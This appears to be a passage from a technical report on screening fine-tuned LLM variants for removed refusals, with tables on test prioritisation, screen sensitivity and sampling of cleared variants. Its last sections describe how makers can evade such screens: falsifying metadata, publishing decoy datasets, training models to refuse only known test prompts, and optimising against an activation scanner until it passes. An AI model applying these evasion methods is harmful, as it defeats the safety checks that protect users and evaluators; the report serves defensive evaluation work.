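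Training data alone can't fully predict how a variant will behave, because Fraser and colleagues found that changing only the random seed moved compliance rates by up to 9 points. They encourage reviewers to consider the trade-off between single runs of five models and five runs of one model, which anyone collecting results to build a predictor also faces. The choice of model matters too, because *DataShield* found that a filter for risky data built with one model transferred unevenly to others, and that models differed in which kinds of task they identified as risky. It averages the assessments of several models to reduce this problem.

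The method has limited use for variants that already exist. It took about 450 seconds on Qwen3-14B, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for training the model, but that time saving doesn't apply to Larch's 80 fine-tunes, which someone else has already trained. Testing their refusals directly would be more informative. The method is better suited to a company that offers fine-tuning as a service and wants to check a customer's data before training.

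The methods differ as much in the access they need as in their accuracy.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Evidence on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage and matrix factorization | A record of parents, and scores for other models | None; capability only |
| BenchPress | A few scores for the variant | Little; mostly capability |
| Comparing answers | Permission to send prompts | Toxicity and bias in 58 models |
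| Activation scan | The weights, and a clean parent for the second check | Compliance in 14 models |
| Training-data prediction | The dataset and the parent's weights | Four datasets on one model |

### Deciding what to test next

The most dangerous-looking variant isn't always the best one to test. Suppose the evaluator will block a variant that is probably unsafe and allow one that is probably safe, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad for each user. Let p be the chance that a variant is unsafe and u its share of use. Without a test, the expected loss is u times the smaller of p and 1 − p. A reliable test would prevent that loss, so the value of the test is the same amount.

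| Larch variant | Chance it is unsafe | Share of use | Expected harm if allowed, p × u | Value of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune advertised as refusing nothing | 95% | 1% | 0.95% | 0.05% |
| Popular 4-bit copy | 5% | 30% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Little-used distilled model | 50% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.25% |

The fine-tune ranks first by danger but last by the value of a test, because the evaluator would block it anyway and would be wrong only 5% of the time. Testing the popular copy is the most valuable, even though it is probably safe. If allowing an unsafe variant is worse than blocking a safe one, the evaluator should multiply p by how many times worse it is before taking the smaller value, which makes testing the popular copy even more urgent.

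When the main concern is deliberate misuse, share of use matters little and capability matters more, because an attacker can use a variant that nobody else runs. The evaluator might instead rank each variant by the chance that it complies with a harmful request, multiplied by the chance that its help is good enough to cause harm. A large, little-known fine-tune would then move up the list.

Both rules need a reasonable value for p, but the features can supply only a rough one. Labels are informative on average. Messenger cites a study by Sokhansanj that found 8,608 repositories of models with weakened safety training. In that study, the modified models complied with 74% to 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals. But some labels are misleading. For example, the "Abliterated" Llama copy behaved much like its parent.

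The evaluator can also rank variants by how uncertain the predictions about them are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a small model to estimate the error of each BenchPress prediction, based on how much different prediction methods disagree and how many similar models and benchmarks are on record. In the fifth of predictions with the lowest estimated error, the median error fell from 4.6 points to 1.8. An evaluator could accept those predictions and run the tests with the highest estimated error.

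Engineers who test configurable software can likewise use failures to choose which variants to test next. They calculate how often tested variants with a certain feature, or pair of features, have failed, then test other variants with the features that failed most often. This finds more failures, but they may all have the same cause. In the full test of JHipster, one pair of options caused 37% of the failures, or about 3,500 failing variants. An engineer who kept testing variants with that pair would learn nothing new after the first few. Once the cause is clear, engineers should mark all the affected variants as faulty and use the remaining tests on untried combinations.

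### What a screen lets through

A screen uses features to flag some variants for full evaluation and clear the rest. Its *sensitivity* is the share of dangerous variants that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of safe variants that it clears.

The screen based on how refusals begin cleared 23 of 35 safe copies, a specificity of 66%. It flagged all ten dangerous ones, which is consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from 72% to 100%. Suppose its sensitivity is 72% and an evaluator uses it on a family of 1,000 variants, 200 of which are dangerous.

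| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 144 | 272 | 416 |
| Cleared | 56 | 528 | 584 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 584 cleared variants, 56 are dangerous. The screen has cut the share of dangerous variants from 20% to 9.6%, but an attacker still has 56 to choose from. If the true sensitivity were 100%, the screen would flag 472 variants and clear 528, none of them dangerous.

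The screen is more useful for finding dangerous variants than for clearing safe ones. About 35% of the flagged variants are dangerous, so fully evaluating 50 of them would find about 17 dangerous variants, compared with ten in a random sample of 50 from the whole family. This advantage depends on how common dangerous variants are. If only 20 of the 1,000 were dangerous, the screen would flag about 14 of them along with 333 safe ones, so 96% of its warnings would be false alarms.

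Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the labels used to measure them. If the grader marks nonsense as harmful, as happened in the tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, a screen that detects broken models will appear to detect dangerous ones.

### Testing the variants the screen cleared

An evaluator who tests only flagged variants will never discover what the screen missed. To find some of the missed variants, the evaluator can also run the full evaluation on a random sample of cleared ones. In the example, a random sample of 60 of the 584 cleared variants would contain about six of the 56 dangerous ones, and the chance that it would contain none is about 1 in 600.

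If all 60 passed, the hypergeometric formula would give 95% confidence that at most 26 of the 584 (4.5%) were dangerous. This limit doesn't depend on how the screen works or on whether anyone has measured its sensitivity correctly. It only requires a random draw from the cleared group and an error-free full evaluation.

Suppose instead that six of the 60 fail. The cleared group then contains an estimated 584 × 6/60, or about 58, dangerous variants. If the evaluator has also tested all 416 flagged variants and found 144 dangerous ones, the screen's estimated sensitivity on this family is 144/(144 + 58), or 71%. At 95% confidence, the screen cleared between 22 and 120 dangerous variants, so its sensitivity could be from 55% to 87%.

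Combining the two groups of results directly would overstate the share of dangerous variants. Together they contain 150 dangerous variants in 476 tests, or 32%, while the true share in the family is 20%. The gap arises because every flagged variant was tested, but each cleared one had only a 60 in 584 chance of being tested. To correct this, the evaluator divides each result by the variant's chance of selection. A dangerous flagged variant then counts once, and a dangerous cleared one counts 584/60, or about 9.73, times. The estimated total is 144 + 6 × 9.73, or about 202 dangerous variants in 1,000.

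The same correction works when the chance of selection rises gradually with a risk score. The evaluator might test every high-scoring variant, and give each middle-scoring variant a one in two chance of selection and each low-scoring variant a one in 50 chance. Every variant still needs some chance of selection. Very small chances make the estimate unstable, because a single failure among the low-scoring variants would count as 50 dangerous variants.

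### New kinds of variant, and developers who adjust the features

A screen is based on past variants, so it can miss variants made in new ways, and people keep finding new ways to modify models. The Gemma copy that passed Messenger's scan is an example. Its maker found that the usual way of removing refusals didn't work properly on Gemma 2 because of the model's architecture, and used another procedure. Both procedures are called "abliteration", but only the usual one lowered the score enough for the scan to detect it.

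Prediction from relatives has the same weakness. Tamura and colleagues say their method is less effective for new architectures without a clear lineage, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos say BenchPress is unreliable for a model unlike any on record. BenchPress predicted the newest models better from middle-period models than from the oldest ones, so an evaluator should keep adding new results. The evaluator should also send any variant that resembles nothing in the record straight to a full evaluation, whatever its risk score.

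A random sample of cleared variants goes out of date too, because its limit doesn't cover variants made after the draw.

Developers can also change the features on purpose. A model's name, tags and description are easy to edit, and leaving out its parent model removes the record of its lineage. A developer can publish a harmless dataset and train on a different one. Developers can also undermine direct tests of refusals by training a model to refuse well-known test prompts and answer everything else.

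Internal activity is harder to adjust, but probably not much harder for someone who has the scanner. DarkIdol passed the scan, and there is no sign that its maker was trying to pass. A developer who was trying could remove the refusals while adding a term to the training objective that keeps the model's internal activity different for harmful and harmless prompts. Because the scan takes less than a minute, the developer could repeat it after every round of training and publish the first version that passes.

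Suppose makers find a way to get 50 of the 144 flagged dangerous variants past the screen. The screen's sensitivity falls from 72% to 47%, and 106 of the 634 cleared variants are now dangerous. A new random sample of 60 cleared variants would contain about ten dangerous ones, up from six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of noticing the change, the evaluator would need to test about 350 cleared variants both before and after it.

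Keeping a screen's prompts and cutoff secret makes it harder to pass on purpose, and so does changing them occasionally. The evaluator can also choose the random sample after the variants are public, so that no developer knows in advance which ones will get the full evaluation.
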